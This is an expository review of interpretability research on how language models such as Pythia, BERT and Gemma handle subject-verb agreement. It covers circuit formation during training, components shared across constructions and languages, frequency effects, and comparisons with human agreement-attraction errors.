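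Different sentence pairs would show how a model chooses which noun the verb agrees with. Patching between Linzen and colleagues' sentence beginnings "The toy of the boys" and "The toy that the boys" would isolate components that respond to the structure, including any that redirect a head's attention from *toy* to *boys*. Ravfogel and colleagues' clause edits in BERT come closer to this test than any of the circuit-tracing experiments described here.

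## How an agreement circuit forms and shrinks during training

Nearly all the circuits described so far come from models that had finished training. If a model starts with simple cues and later acquires a rule, its earlier states should show this. Researchers can check this in the Pythia models, which come with checkpoints, copies saved at many points in training. Each model trains for 143,000 steps and reads about 2.1 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per step.

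In these checkpoints, simple cues come first, and something closer to a rule follows within the first 2% of training. The components behind it keep changing for most of the remaining training. Some errors that seem to come from the cues persist or even return, so the rule-like behavior does not fully replace the cues.

### The first 2,000 steps

In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) followed ten training runs for each Pythia model size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They scored sentence openings like "The athlete near the bike" separately from ones like "The athlete near the bikes" instead of averaging over both types.

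At first, the models prefer the more frequent form of each verb, which is *is* over *are* but *admire* over *admires*. Somewhere between steps 128 and 512, they start to agree with the noun just before the verb. Accuracy rises sharply on "The athletes near the bikes are" and drops on "The athlete near the bikes is". After that, accuracy improves on every type of sentence. Average accuracy shows little of this, because gains on some sentences cancel losses on others.

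Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the first two stages reflect a more general pattern, in which transformers first learn how frequent single words are, then pairs of words, then triples. Some of their evidence comes from verbs like *admires* that the model splits into two tokens. To predict the second token from the noun, the model has to use information from two tokens back instead of one, and it does reach the nearest-noun stage later for these verbs.

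The first stage also shows that a model's default form can differ from verb to verb, which may explain some of the disagreement about whether the default is singular or plural. This variation can't explain why the LSTM that Jumelet and colleagues studied defaulted to the less frequent form.

Yao and colleagues tested ten runs of Pythia-410M and one of Pythia-1B, using only forms of *be* and *have*. At steps 256 and 512, the models always preferred the singular, and every model scored below 2% under strict scoring, which requires the right verb for both sentences of a pair. By step 2,000, the ten smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9% (range 88.5% to 100%). Strict scoring can't show whether the models went through a stage of agreeing with the nearest noun in between, because both sentences of a pair end in the same noun, and a model that agrees with that noun always gets one of them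 wrong.

A probe can predict the verb's number somewhat earlier in training than the model can use it well. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Pythia-410M to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. The probes improved fastest around step 300, and the model's accuracy on a set of agreement tests did so around step 1,400.

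I would not infer from this that the model knows the subject's number for a thousand steps before using it.

Every sentence in the probe's data had at least one attractor, so the last word before the verb was often a noun of the opposite number, which was enough to infer the answer. A classifier given only that word was right 84.7% of the time. The probe's accuracy reached 93% only after about 1,000 steps, so its early improvement may partly reflect the attractor. Wang and colleagues subtracted the score of a control probe, which should remove some of this effect.

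### Necessity and sufficiency

Yao and colleagues use necessity and sufficiency to find out which components produce the behaviour at each checkpoint. For the pair "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", let $G_{\text{sg}}$ and $G_{\text{pl}}$ be the logarithm of P(is)/P(are) after the singular and the plural subject, averaged over many such pairs. For a set of components $C$, the two measures are

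$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G_{\text{sg}} - G_{\text{ablated}}}{G_{\text{sg}}} \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_{\text{sg}} - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G_{\text{sg}} - G_{\text{pl}}}$$

$G_{\text{ablated}}$ is the gap on the first sentence when the researchers set $C$ to its average activity, and $G_{\text{swapped}}$ is the gap when they set $C$ to its activity from the second sentence. They also run every pair in the other direction, starting from the plural sentence.

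In the fully trained Pythia-1B, the gap is 3.48 for the original sentences and −3.48 for their partners, so the right verb is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. Ablating the final circuit reduces the gap to 0.76, so the right verb is only about twice as probable. Necessity is therefore (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48, or 78%. Swapping the circuit's activity moves the gap to −2.29, so the other verb becomes about ten times as probable. Sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29)/(3.48 + 3.48), or 83%.

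### Fewer neurons and different heads

At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues used RelP to rank the neurons at the subject's position and estimated how many of the top neurons it takes for both measures to reach 50%. They also scored each attention head at the position before the verb as the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. The table shows the results for Pythia-1B, where L15 H7 is head 7 in layer 15, the last layer.

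| Step | Subject neurons needed | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

Most of the neurons that remain important were already important earlier in training. All 21 neurons at step 18,000 are among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them are still in the final set. But the neurons' influence on the verb went mainly through L15 H7 early in training and mainly through L13 H7 later. Yao and colleagues found this by patching individual neurons while preventing the effect from passing through one head or the other.

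The ten runs of Pythia-410M also needed fewer neurons for agreement as training went on. At step 2,000 they needed between 345 and 766. By the end, eight of them needed between 6 and 58, although the number did not fall steadily in every run. The other two had sudden setbacks in training, and their counts jumped at the same time. One of these lost much of its ability to make verbs agree, relearned it late and finished with 255 neurons. Agreement seems to start out spread over many neurons whenever a model learns or relearns it.

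The heads are less predictable. The leading head changed in six of the ten runs. The new one was in an earlier layer in three of those runs, a later layer in two and the same layer in one. No model had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

The models became less accurate as their circuits shrank. Median accuracy in the ten runs fell from 96.9% at step 2,000 to 91.7% at the end, and Pythia-1B's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 94.8%. The errors at the end of training occur in sentences with an attractor of the opposite number. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training gradually purifies a rule, because a purer rule should produce fewer of these errors.

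### Whether the algorithm stays the same

The components that perform a task can change during training while the steps they carry out stay the same. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* by tracking circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Agreement was one of their four tasks, but they used a different one to test whether the steps stayed the same. In that task, the model had to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with *Mary*.

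In that circuit, some heads detect that *John* is repeated, others pass this information on, and a last group raises the probability of *Mary* or lowers that of *John*. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each step went through the expected heads. Once the circuit had formed, the share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. It stayed fairly stable even though individual heads started and stopped taking part. In Pythia-160M, for instance, one head started copying names after 4 billion tokens and stopped at 30 billion, while the model kept doing the task.

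For agreement, they measured only performance and the size and overlap of the circuits, so the claim that the algorithm stays the same during training is an extrapolation. The results from Pythia-1B support it in broad terms. Both early and late in training, neurons at the subject encode whether it is singular or plural, and an attention head in one of the last layers carries that information to the position before the verb.

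Earlier in training, L15 H7 took the number almost entirely from the subject's position, but by the end, L13 H7 also takes it from the preposition, with about half the effect. A head in layer 13 leaves two more layers of neurons that can turn the number into a verb form, while a head in the last layer leaves hardly any. Whether the model still uses the same algorithm depends on how coarsely one describes it.

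Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied what the components respond to. They used crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn one shared set of features for several checkpoints, so researchers can track a feature over time. For Pythia-1B, they compared checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, or roughly steps 500, 2,000 and 136,000. They estimated how much ablating each feature would harm agreement at each checkpoint.

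Many of the early features respond to specific pieces of words, such as the *-ans* in *vans*, while features that matter later respond to broader classes, such as plural nouns for people. One feature that detects prepositions has 99% of its total effect at the last checkpoint, which fits the preposition's growing role in the circuit that Yao and colleagues describe.

This is the best evidence that the model's representations become more general, and the change continues after accuracy has levelled off. But Bayazit and colleagues labelled the features by hand and looked only at the middle layer. Some specific detectors also remain, such as a feature for the word *woman*, which has 55% of its effect at the first checkpoint, 10% at the second and 34% at the last.

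### The final circuit in Pythia-1B

The final circuit consists of L13 H7 and 18 neurons. Ten of these neurons are at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, and detect plural nouns. Yao and colleagues tested them on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and 144 other words. One neuron in layer 9 had an average activity of 3.55 for plural nouns, −0.11 for singular nouns and −0.09 for words that aren't nouns. So at this stage the circuit marks only plural nouns.

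L13 H7 carries this signal to the position before the verb, where the other eight neurons respond to it. Three favour the right verb. One of these is active after plural subjects and two after singular ones, so the singular now has its own signal. The remaining five favour the wrong verb, and ablating all five increases the gap by 24.7%. It is unclear why the model has them.

The head's output at this position has 256 numbers, but a single direction carries nearly all of its effect on agreement. Swapping the value along that direction has a sufficiency of 71%, compared with 68% for the whole head. Because Yao and colleagues found the direction with distributed alignment search, this swap alone is weak evidence. As a better check, they average out the other 255 dimensions and leave the model's own value along this one. The gap stays about the same, at 3.64.

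The circuit, which came from sentences with a prepositional phrase, also works on other types.

| Type of sentence | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| No other noun | The guard | 67% | 78% |
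| Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

The circuit also works for 13 new subjects (82% sufficiency) and 36 new verbs (85% sufficiency), which is strong evidence that it doesn't depend on particular words.

The subject comes first in all the examples in the table, so they don't rule out a circuit that carries the number of the first noun. A less prominent test addresses this better, using phrases like "At the office, the guard near the doctors", where the subject is the second of three nouns. Sufficiency is still 85%. However, the opening phrases always contain a singular noun for a place, while the subjects are people, so the model may be able to ignore the first noun in ways that have little to do with grammar.

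### What the circuit leaves out

The circuit fails only partly when an adverb is added. After "The guard near the doctors often", swapping the circuit's activity moves the gap from 3.70 to 0.56, whereas a complete reversal would move it to −3.87, so sufficiency is 42%. The model still handles these sentences well, so other components must account for much of the agreement. Yao and colleagues suspect that the eight neurons before the verb work only directly after a noun phrase. If so, the model uses the same first part of the mechanism across constructions but has more than one way of producing the verb.

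Patching the circuit's activity from sentences like "The guard" into longer ones gave a sufficiency of only 53% to 59%, compared with 85% to 93% in the opposite direction. One possible reason is that the subject in "The guard" is the last word before the verb, so the model may rely less on the head.

The circuit is also partly a product of the researchers' choices. They combined neurons from the RelP ranking with a few picked by hand using another method, which gave them 21 candidates, and then removed three that made little difference. They describe the result as a compact account of one route, not the complete mechanism. L15 H2 remains as a weaker second route, and neurons at the preposition also carry number. The researchers left out the feed-forward network in layer 0 because ablating it damages the model's predictions too much, but they suspect that this network constructs the number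 signal.

Within the layers and positions considered, the selected neurons do almost as well as the full set, which is about 6,000 times as large. Using all the neurons raises necessity only from 78% to 83% and sufficiency from 83% to 88%.

The larger gap is in explaining how the model finds the subject. The ten neurons respond to plural nouns even when only *The* comes before them, so they would presumably respond to a plural attractor too. The model must then choose between the nouns in some other way, most likely through what L13 H7 attends to. Yao and colleagues did not trace what directs that head's attention, and each of their pairs varies only the subject's number, as in the earlier circuit studies.

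### Rare verbs and lopsided pairs

The Pythia models first learn to use the frequency of a verb form as a cue. To find out whether frequency still matters after training, Wei, Garrette and colleagues trained BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia, so they could control how often a verb appeared in each model's training data (*Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, 2021).

They first compared subject-verb pairs that had occurred together in a training sentence with pairs that had not. A model that had memorised word pairs would perform at chance on the unseen pairs.

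| Sentences | Pair seen in training | Pair not seen |
|---|---|---|
| From Wikipedia | 3.3% errors | 8.8% errors |
| Nonsense | 15.6% errors | 17.6% errors |

BERT did far better than chance on subject-verb pairs it hadn't seen in training, so it must have learned something more general than a list of memorized pairs. But the relative frequency of the two verb forms had a large effect. In nonsense sentences, BERT was wrong 2.2% of the time when the correct form was at least 16 times as frequent as the wrong one, and 62.5% of the time when the wrong form was at least 16 times as frequent as the correct one.

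To separate the effect of a verb's rarity from that of an imbalance between its singular and plural forms, Wei and colleagues removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs from the training text and put back a fixed number of them. When they kept the two forms equally frequent, BERT's agreement errors fell steadily as they raised the number from 1 to 10,000. A probe's errors in classifying verb forms as singular or plural fell similarly. So with rare verbs, BERT may be applying the right rule without correctly representing which form is singular and which is plural.

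This explanation fails when one form of a verb is much more frequent than the other. Making the wrong form more frequent increased BERT's errors, but the probe could identify the right form's number as well as before. BERT may be adding the effects of number and frequency. Suppose, for illustration, that the subject's number adds 2 to the log odds of the right verb. If the wrong form is 16 times as frequent, its frequency might subtract ln 16, or about 2.8. The total would be about −0.8, so BERT would output the wrong verb even though the subject's number favored the right one. Wei and colleagues point out that BERT might instead have no rule for such verbs, and their experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

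Larger models seem to cope well with rare words. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested models with up to 70 billion parameters on many kinds of grammatical contrast, and replacing common words with very rare ones lowered accuracy by only 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points. These are averages over all the contrasts, so the effect on agreement could be larger. Rare verbs caused BERT less trouble than verbs with one form much more common than the other, so testing the larger models on verbs of the second kind would be more informative.

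### Cues that lead to a rule

Cues and rules need not be rivals during training, because a cue can help a model find the rule. Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, demonstrated this with small two-layer transformers. All the nouns in each training sentence had the same number, as in "the singer by the dancer sings", so the training text never showed whether the verb agrees with its subject, the first noun or the latest noun. The only hint was that some subjects occurred with a given verb more often than others. A verb's *r*-th most common subject had a probability proportional to

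$$\frac{1}{r^{\alpha}}$$

All permitted subjects are equally likely when $\alpha = 0$, but when $\alpha = 3$, the second most common is only an eighth as likely as the first.

The hardest test used sentences like "By the climbers the driver by the writers hunts", where the subject is between two attractors and none of the nouns had occurred with the verb in training. Accuracy was nearly perfect when $\alpha$ was about 1.4 and poor at both extremes. Models trained on pairings that were too varied failed to identify which noun belonged to the verb, while those trained on pairings that were too predictable relied on particular pairs and failed on new ones. Hobbs and McCoy found an average $\alpha$ of 1.43 in speech to children, but they caution against reading much into the match because their sentences were so artificial.

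Whether a model stops relying on cues also depends on the kind of sentence and the amount of training text. *Language acquisition* (2023) reports that 48 GPT-2 models trained on a fairly small collection of Wikipedia articles never did better than chance on incongruent sentences in the hardest construction, although they did well on the congruent ones, where a cue is enough.

The Pythia models therefore seem to have moved from using cues to using something more like a rule, but mostly before step 2,000. The later shrinking is harder to interpret. Yao and colleagues compare it to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and later replaces this with a smaller, more general solution. But at step 2,000 the models already chose the right verbs in nearly all the test pairs, including those with attractors, which memorisation could hardly explain. The early circuit may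 have been just as general as the later one and only used more components. Yao and colleagues ran their transfer tests only on the final circuit. Running them on the 555 neurons and two heads from step 2,000 would show whether later training made the mechanism more general or only smaller.

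## Whether constructions and languages share the same components

A model with one agreement rule should use the same components in every construction, and a multilingual model might also use them in every language with agreement. Several studies have counted how many neurons, attention heads or features different constructions or languages share. They find more overlap for agreement than for most other parts of grammar, mainly within a language and to a lesser extent between languages. But much of the overlap may come from a common representation of number, or from a signal that two words don't match, and neither identifies the subject.

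### How much overlap to expect by chance

If a researcher picks $k$ neurons at random from a network of $N$, and then does so again, the two selections share on average

$$\frac{k^2}{N}$$

neurons. When Mueller and colleagues compared agreement in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish, they took the 30 most influential neurons for each construction in each language. By their count XGLM has 25,600 neurons, so two random selections of 30 would share 0.035 neurons on average, and would have at least one in common about 3.5% of the time. For multilingual BERT, with 9,984 neurons, that probability is 8.6%. A single shared neuron is therefore already more than one would expect, and an overlap can be statistically significant and still be small.

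Within English, the constructions shared many of their top neurons in both models. In XGLM, the overlap between languages was significant for every pair of constructions but much lower than the overlap within a language. It was also no higher when the construction was the same in both languages than when it differed. The neurons shared between languages therefore don't seem to be specific to any construction. A neuron that marks plural nouns in both English and French would produce this pattern.

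In multilingual BERT, the languages shared hardly any agreement neurons beyond chance, except in some comparisons involving prepositional phrases. But the model used similar layers for agreement in each language, more so than separate BERT models trained on one language each. Mueller and colleagues suggest that processing text from left to right, as XGLM does, leads a model to represent sentence structure differently than filling in hidden words does.

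Multilingual BERT may also be a poor model for this comparison. On simple sentences, changing the subject's number barely changed the balance between the two verb forms (a total effect near 0), but patching a well-chosen group of neurons had an effect of about 340. Many other neurons must normally cancel that group's influence, so the 30 neurons with the largest individual effects may be weak evidence of how the whole model chooses a verb.

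### Sixty-seven phenomena in seven models

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) compares agreement with the rest of grammar to test whether agreement is special. The study used seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters and BLiMP, a benchmark that covers 67 phenomena of English grammar with 1,000 sentence pairs each. The two sentences in a pair are almost the same, but only one is grammatical.

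Their method comes from neuroscience, where researchers find the brain regions that process faces by comparing responses to faces and to other objects. Here the comparison is between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A unit here is one entry in a layer's output vector. The researchers recorded every unit at the last token of each sentence, ignored whether its activity was positive or negative, and calculated

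$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{good}} - \bar{a}_{\text{bad}}}{\sqrt{s^2_{\text{good}}/n + s^2_{\text{bad}}/n}}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average size of the unit's activity, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ the number of sentences. With averages of 2.0 and 1.7, standard deviations of 1 and 1,000 sentences of each kind (invented values), $t$ is about 6.7. For each phenomenon they kept the 1% of units with the highest $t$. In Gemma 3 4B, that is 870 of 87,040 units, and two random selections of this size would share about nine, or 1%.

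The search gave stable results. When the researchers split a phenomenon's sentence pairs in half and searched each half separately, the two selections shared 63% to 95% of their units. When they took only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them ungrammatical, the overlap fell to 1%. The high overlap therefore can't be due to a few units that are unusually active in every sentence.

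Next they set each phenomenon's units to zero and tested the model on pairs they had not used in the search. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop was 20.9 points in Gemma but only 0.8 in DeepSeek's model. The gap between selected and random units was smaller under other settings. Replacing activity with an average instead of zero lowered accuracy by 7.9 points for the selected units and 5.8 for random ones. Zeroing 5% of the units instead of 1% lowered it by 15.2 and 12.7 points.

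### Three kinds of agreement

BLiMP covers three kinds of agreement in English. Verbs must match their subjects, determiners like *this* and *these* must match their nouns, and pronouns like *herself* and *themselves* must match the nouns they refer to. The table shows the average share of units that two phenomena have in common.

| Kind of agreement | Example | With the same kind | With the other two kinds | With the rest of grammar |
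|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | these keys | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| Subject and verb | the keys are | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Pronoun and noun | the girls saw themselves | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

All of these figures are well above the 1% expected by chance, and in each row agreement phenomena overlap more with one another than with the rest of grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category for the models. Within most of linguists' other categories, phenomena share far fewer units. Those involving quantifiers, for example, share only 2.1%.

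Still, two tests of subject-verb agreement share only 40% of their units, while two halves of a single test share at least 63%. Many of the units must therefore be specific to a construction or to the way the benchmark tests it.

Some of the overlap may be unrelated to grammar. As a control, the researchers replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the sentence grammatical. The units that responded to this change overlapped by 13.3% with the agreement units. That is almost as much as pronoun agreement overlaps with the other two kinds of agreement, and more than any kind of agreement overlaps with the rest of grammar.

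No unit was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena. The most widely shared unit, in Gemma, was in the top 1% for 52. Kryvosheieva and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper (December 2025) that their results rule out general-purpose syntax units, but in the published version they write only that the results argue against them. The weaker wording is better, because a unit could contribute a little to every phenomenon without reaching the top 1% for any.

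The search also probably doesn't find the units that choose the verb. At the last token, the model has already processed the verb and can detect that it doesn't match. Because the method ignores the sign of a unit's activity, it would also miss a unit that is −1 for singular subjects and +1 for plural ones. The search is better at finding units that respond to a mismatch. In a further search, the units for verb and determiner agreement were mostly in the final layers, and mostly in the output of feed-forward networks rather than attention. By those layers, the model has probably already found the words that need to match.

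### Similar languages share more

Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the search in Russian and Chinese, using only Gemma. Russian agreement shared 10.0% of its units with English agreement, about twice as much as with the rest of English grammar. Chinese verbs don't change with their subject, so the Chinese tests covered pronouns and classifiers. A classifier is a word that links a number to a noun and has to suit that noun. On average, the Chinese constructions shared 2.2% of their units with English agreement, and the overlap for pronouns alone was no greater than expected by chance.

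The researchers compared subject-verb agreement in 90 languages. Czech and Serbo-Croatian shared 71.8% of their units, the most of any pair, while some pairs, such as Tamil and Breton, shared none. Among the 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, pairs with more similar syntax tended to share more units (a rank correlation of 0.46). But languages with similar syntax are often close relatives with similar words and endings, which could also explain why Czech and Serbo-Croatian share units. The correlation doesn't separate the two explanations.

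### Attention heads in 29 languages

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* used patching to compare languages, measuring each attention head's importance by its effect on the verb itself. The prompts resemble an entry in a grammar book, such as "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he". The researchers replaced each head's output with its output for another pronoun, such as *I*, and measured how far this moved the model's preference towards the other verb form. This gave one number per head for each language. In each of six models, they then correlated these numbers between every pair of languages.

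Among the 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject in these tests, the average correlation was 0.59. It was highest for *I* versus *you* (0.63 or 0.69, depending on the direction of the patch). For *he* versus *they*, which is closest to the contrast between "the key is" and "the keys are", it was 0.54 or 0.56. The researchers ignored the sign of each head's effect, so a head that promotes the right ending in Spanish and suppresses it in Russian would count as a match.

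Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish use the same verb form for every subject. For comparisons with these languages, the researchers measured how much each patch raised the score of the expected form. By this measure, the maps of languages with agreement were much more similar to one another than to those of these four. English fell in between. In all six models, its map was more like those of languages with agreement when the contrast required changing *speak* to *speaks*.

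They conclude that models share components when two languages require the same grammatical operation. Noise could explain part of their evidence. When the verb form stays the same, swapping the pronoun may hardly change the verb's score, and the resulting map would be mostly noise and wouldn't correlate with other maps. The maps for the four languages without agreement were also fairly dissimilar from one another, as one would expect if they were mostly noise.

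The attention patterns give some independent support. In languages with agreement, the most important heads directed 29% of their attention to the pronoun, compared with 18% in languages without agreement. Heads that ranked among the top 20 in two languages with agreement also divided their attention similarly in both, with an average similarity of 0.93. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers distinguished only the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else. Everything else got about two thirds of the attention, so quite different heads could still get a high similarity score.

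The pronoun is the only word in these prompts that could be the subject, so the model didn't have to distinguish it from other candidates. The heads only had to carry its person and number to the verb.

### One plural feature in several languages

Even if languages share few neurons, they may share directions that combine many neurons. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for such directions with sparse autoencoders. They used the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, trained mostly on English text, and that of Aya 23 8B, built for 23 languages.

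For each language, they trained probes for properties like number, gender and tense, and kept the 32 autoencoder features with the largest estimated effect on each probe. The overlap between two languages' lists, measured as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was as high as 50%, or about 21 shared features out of 32. Two random lists would share at least one feature less than 5% of the time, since the autoencoder has more than 22,000 features. One feature was near the top of the list in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

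Ablating every feature that at least two languages shared lowered the average accuracy of Llama's probes to 61%. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. These results show what the probes rely on, but Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a strong effect on a probe had little effect on the text the model generated.

They therefore also changed the model's translations between English, French, German and Turkish by forcing a single feature to a multiple of its highest normal activity. This often changed the number, gender or tense of the translation as intended and rarely changed the other properties. For some properties one feature wasn't enough, and extreme values sometimes made the model produce nonsense.

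A single feature that has the same effect in several languages is better evidence of sharing than any count of neurons, but it does not show that the languages share an agreement rule. In "These keys to the cabinet are old, and they stick," the words *these*, *are* and *they* are all plural because *keys* is plural, and a model could use one plural feature for all three. But it has to find the right noun differently for each word. For *these*, it is usually the next noun. For *are*, it is the head of the subject. For *they*, it is the noun the pronoun refers back to, which may be in an earlier sentence.

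Such a model would have three rules, or three sets of cues, that use the same plural feature. Its components would overlap across the three kinds of agreement, and forcing the feature on would make all three words plural. But the mechanism that picks out the right noun could be entirely separate for each kind.

### From overlap to transfer

Overlap shows that two constructions depend on some of the same components, but those components may do different things in each. A transfer test, like those Yao and colleagues ran on their circuit, is more demanding because an intervention found in one construction must also change the output as predicted in another. A similar test across languages succeeded in Gemma, where the English number direction flipped the number of Spanish verbs.

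Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested each set of units only on its own phenomenon. They did not, for example, ablate the units for determiner agreement and measure accuracy on verbs. They describe their analyses as primarily correlational. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* likewise patched activity within languages but not from one language into another.

Kumon and Yanaka (2026) came closer to a transfer test in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, although agreement was not their main subject. They studied filler-gap dependencies, in which a word belongs to a position later in the sentence. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", *who* is the object of *liked*, so the sentence can end there. After "The man knows that the teacher liked", an object such as *her* must follow. They patched Pythia-1B on seven such constructions, including questions and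 relative clauses.

The same three attention heads, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9, carried the information to the verb in these constructions. A control task about capital cities gave a different pattern. A common construction and one about 15 times rarer ended up with the same heads, but the rarer one took longer during training. The patching results for the common construction were close to their final pattern by step 4,000, while those for the rarer one were still short of theirs at step 10,000.

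Negative polarity items gave a different result. These are words like *any* and *ever* that need a suitable context, such as a negation or a question. Kumon and Yanaka tested eight such contexts and found that the important heads and layers varied between them. They suggest this is because the contexts differ in meaning as well as structure. This makes the filler-gap result more convincing, because the method evidently doesn't always find a shared mechanism.

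The BLiMP overlaps also suggest, but only weakly, that constructions share components. Filler-gap phenomena share 13.2% of their units with one another, and phenomena involving negative polarity items share 6.8%. An overlap of 13.2% gives little reason to expect that a few heads do similar work in every construction, though the comparison is limited because the two studies used different models and sentences. Constructions can therefore share a mechanism even when few of their units overlap.

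A failed transfer can be misleading too. Kumon and Yanaka also used distributed alignment search to learn a direction from all but one construction, then tested it on the remaining one. The direction did poorly when the test sentences had new words and a new template, while patching gave consistent results on both sets. The direction had probably overfitted the training sentences, so its failure didn't mean that the constructions had separate mechanisms.

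In their last experiment, Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the output of the three heads by up to 2 and tested the model on BLiMP. Accuracy on filler-gap sentences rose or stayed at its ceiling. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement also improved, but only in the tests where a prepositional phrase or relative clause puts another noun between the subject and verb. They suggest that the heads may track hierarchical structure in general.

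This is the most interesting result here for the rule hypothesis. The researchers found the heads without using number at all, yet the heads help with agreement exactly where a model has to choose between nouns. They also come before layer 13, where the main head of Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit in the same model reads the subject's number. They could help direct that head's attention to the subject, but nobody has traced this connection.

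The effect may also be less specific. Amplifying the heads improved accuracy on quantifiers and on negative polarity items, even though patching had found no shared mechanism for the latter. Perhaps the heads just give earlier words more weight relative to recent ones. That alone would reduce errors caused by an attractor, since the subject comes before the attractor in all of these agreement tests.

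## Agreement attraction in people and in models

People make attraction errors too. Native speakers who would reject "The key are on the table" sometimes say "The key to the cabinets are on the table". They know the rule and still break it, so attraction errors alone don't show that a model lacks the rule. But people's errors follow a detailed pattern, and a model that makes errors for the same reasons should show the same pattern.

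### Errors in speaking and reading

Bock and Miller made the first systematic study of these errors in 1991. Their participants heard the beginning of a sentence, such as "The key to the cabinets", then repeated it and finished the sentence. Wagers, Lau and Phillips (2009), in *Agreement attraction in comprehension*, give averages for the many experiments that followed. Speakers wrongly used a plural verb after 13% of beginnings with a singular subject and a plural attractor, but wrongly used a singular verb after only 3% of beginnings with a plural subject and a singular attractor.

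In people, attraction depends more on the attractor's place in the structure than on its distance from the verb. In beginnings like "The inscription on the doors of the toilets", the middle noun causes more errors than the last one, which is closer to the verb. Attractors also cause fewer errors inside a relative clause ("The editor who rejected the books") than in a prepositional phrase. Speakers make about as many errors in questions like "Are the helicopter for the flights safe?", where the verb comes before both nouns, as they do in statements.

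Wagers and colleagues studied agreement in reading, where people see a verb instead of choosing one. Participants pressed a key to reveal each word, and the computer recorded how long they spent on it. A verb with the wrong number slows readers down, and the delay is often clearest on the next word. The table gives average reading times for that word, in milliseconds, from two of their experiments.

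| Type of sentence | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| The slogan on the poster … | 314 | 416 |
| The slogan on the posters … | 321 | 358 |
| The driver who the runner … | 337 | 399 |
| The drivers who the runner … | 331 | 341 |

A plural attractor removes much of the slowdown in reading that a wrong verb causes. In the relative clauses, it removes nearly all of the slowdown, even though the subject, *runner*, is right next to the verb and the attractor, *drivers*, comes before both. When the verb is right, the attractor makes almost no difference, a contrast researchers call the grammaticality asymmetry. Singular and plural subjects also differ. When Wagers and colleagues made the subject of the relative clause plural, the other noun no longer affected how much a wrong verb slowed readers.

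In another experiment, 16 people judged whether sentences were acceptable. They accepted a wrong plural verb 25% of the time after a singular attractor and 55% of the time after a plural one. The attractor made little difference when the verb was right, which people accepted 93% of the time after a singular attractor and 91% after a plural one.

### A distorted subject or the wrong noun

Laurinavichyute (2021), in *Similarity-based Interference and Faulty Encoding Accounts of Sentence Processing*, compares two families of theories about such errors. Faulty-encoding theories hold that people sometimes store the wrong number for the subject. In one version, the plural feature of *cabinets* spreads upwards through the phrase until the whole subject counts as plural. This explains why deeply embedded attractors cause fewer errors, since the feature has further to travel. If only plural nouns,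 not singular ones, carry a number feature, it also explains why plural attractors cause most of the errors.

Wagers and colleagues object that a subject stored as plural should make wrong verbs seem right and right verbs seem wrong equally often. A rough calculation with their acceptance rates shows the size of the problem. Let $q$ be the share of trials on which a plural attractor makes the reader store a plural subject. To explain the 55%, we need

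$$0.25\,(1-q) + 0.93\,q = 0.55$$

which gives a $q$ of about 0.44. People should then accept the correct sentences only 0.93 × 0.56 + 0.25 × 0.44, or 63% of the time. They accepted 91%.

Wagers and colleagues prefer cue-based retrieval, in which the verb prompts a search of memory, much like a keyword search. For *are*, the cues are "subject" and "plural". In "The key to the cabinets are", *key* matches the first cue and *cabinets* the second, so the search sometimes returns *cabinets* and the reader doesn't notice the error. When the verb is *is*, *key* matches both cues, so the search rarely returns *cabinets*. It is unclear whether every verb prompts such a search, or only a verb that violates the reader's expectation.

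This theory is compatible with people having a rule. One of the cues is the noun's role as subject, so the search uses sentence structure but sometimes still returns the wrong noun, like the blurred rule in the first section's toy example.

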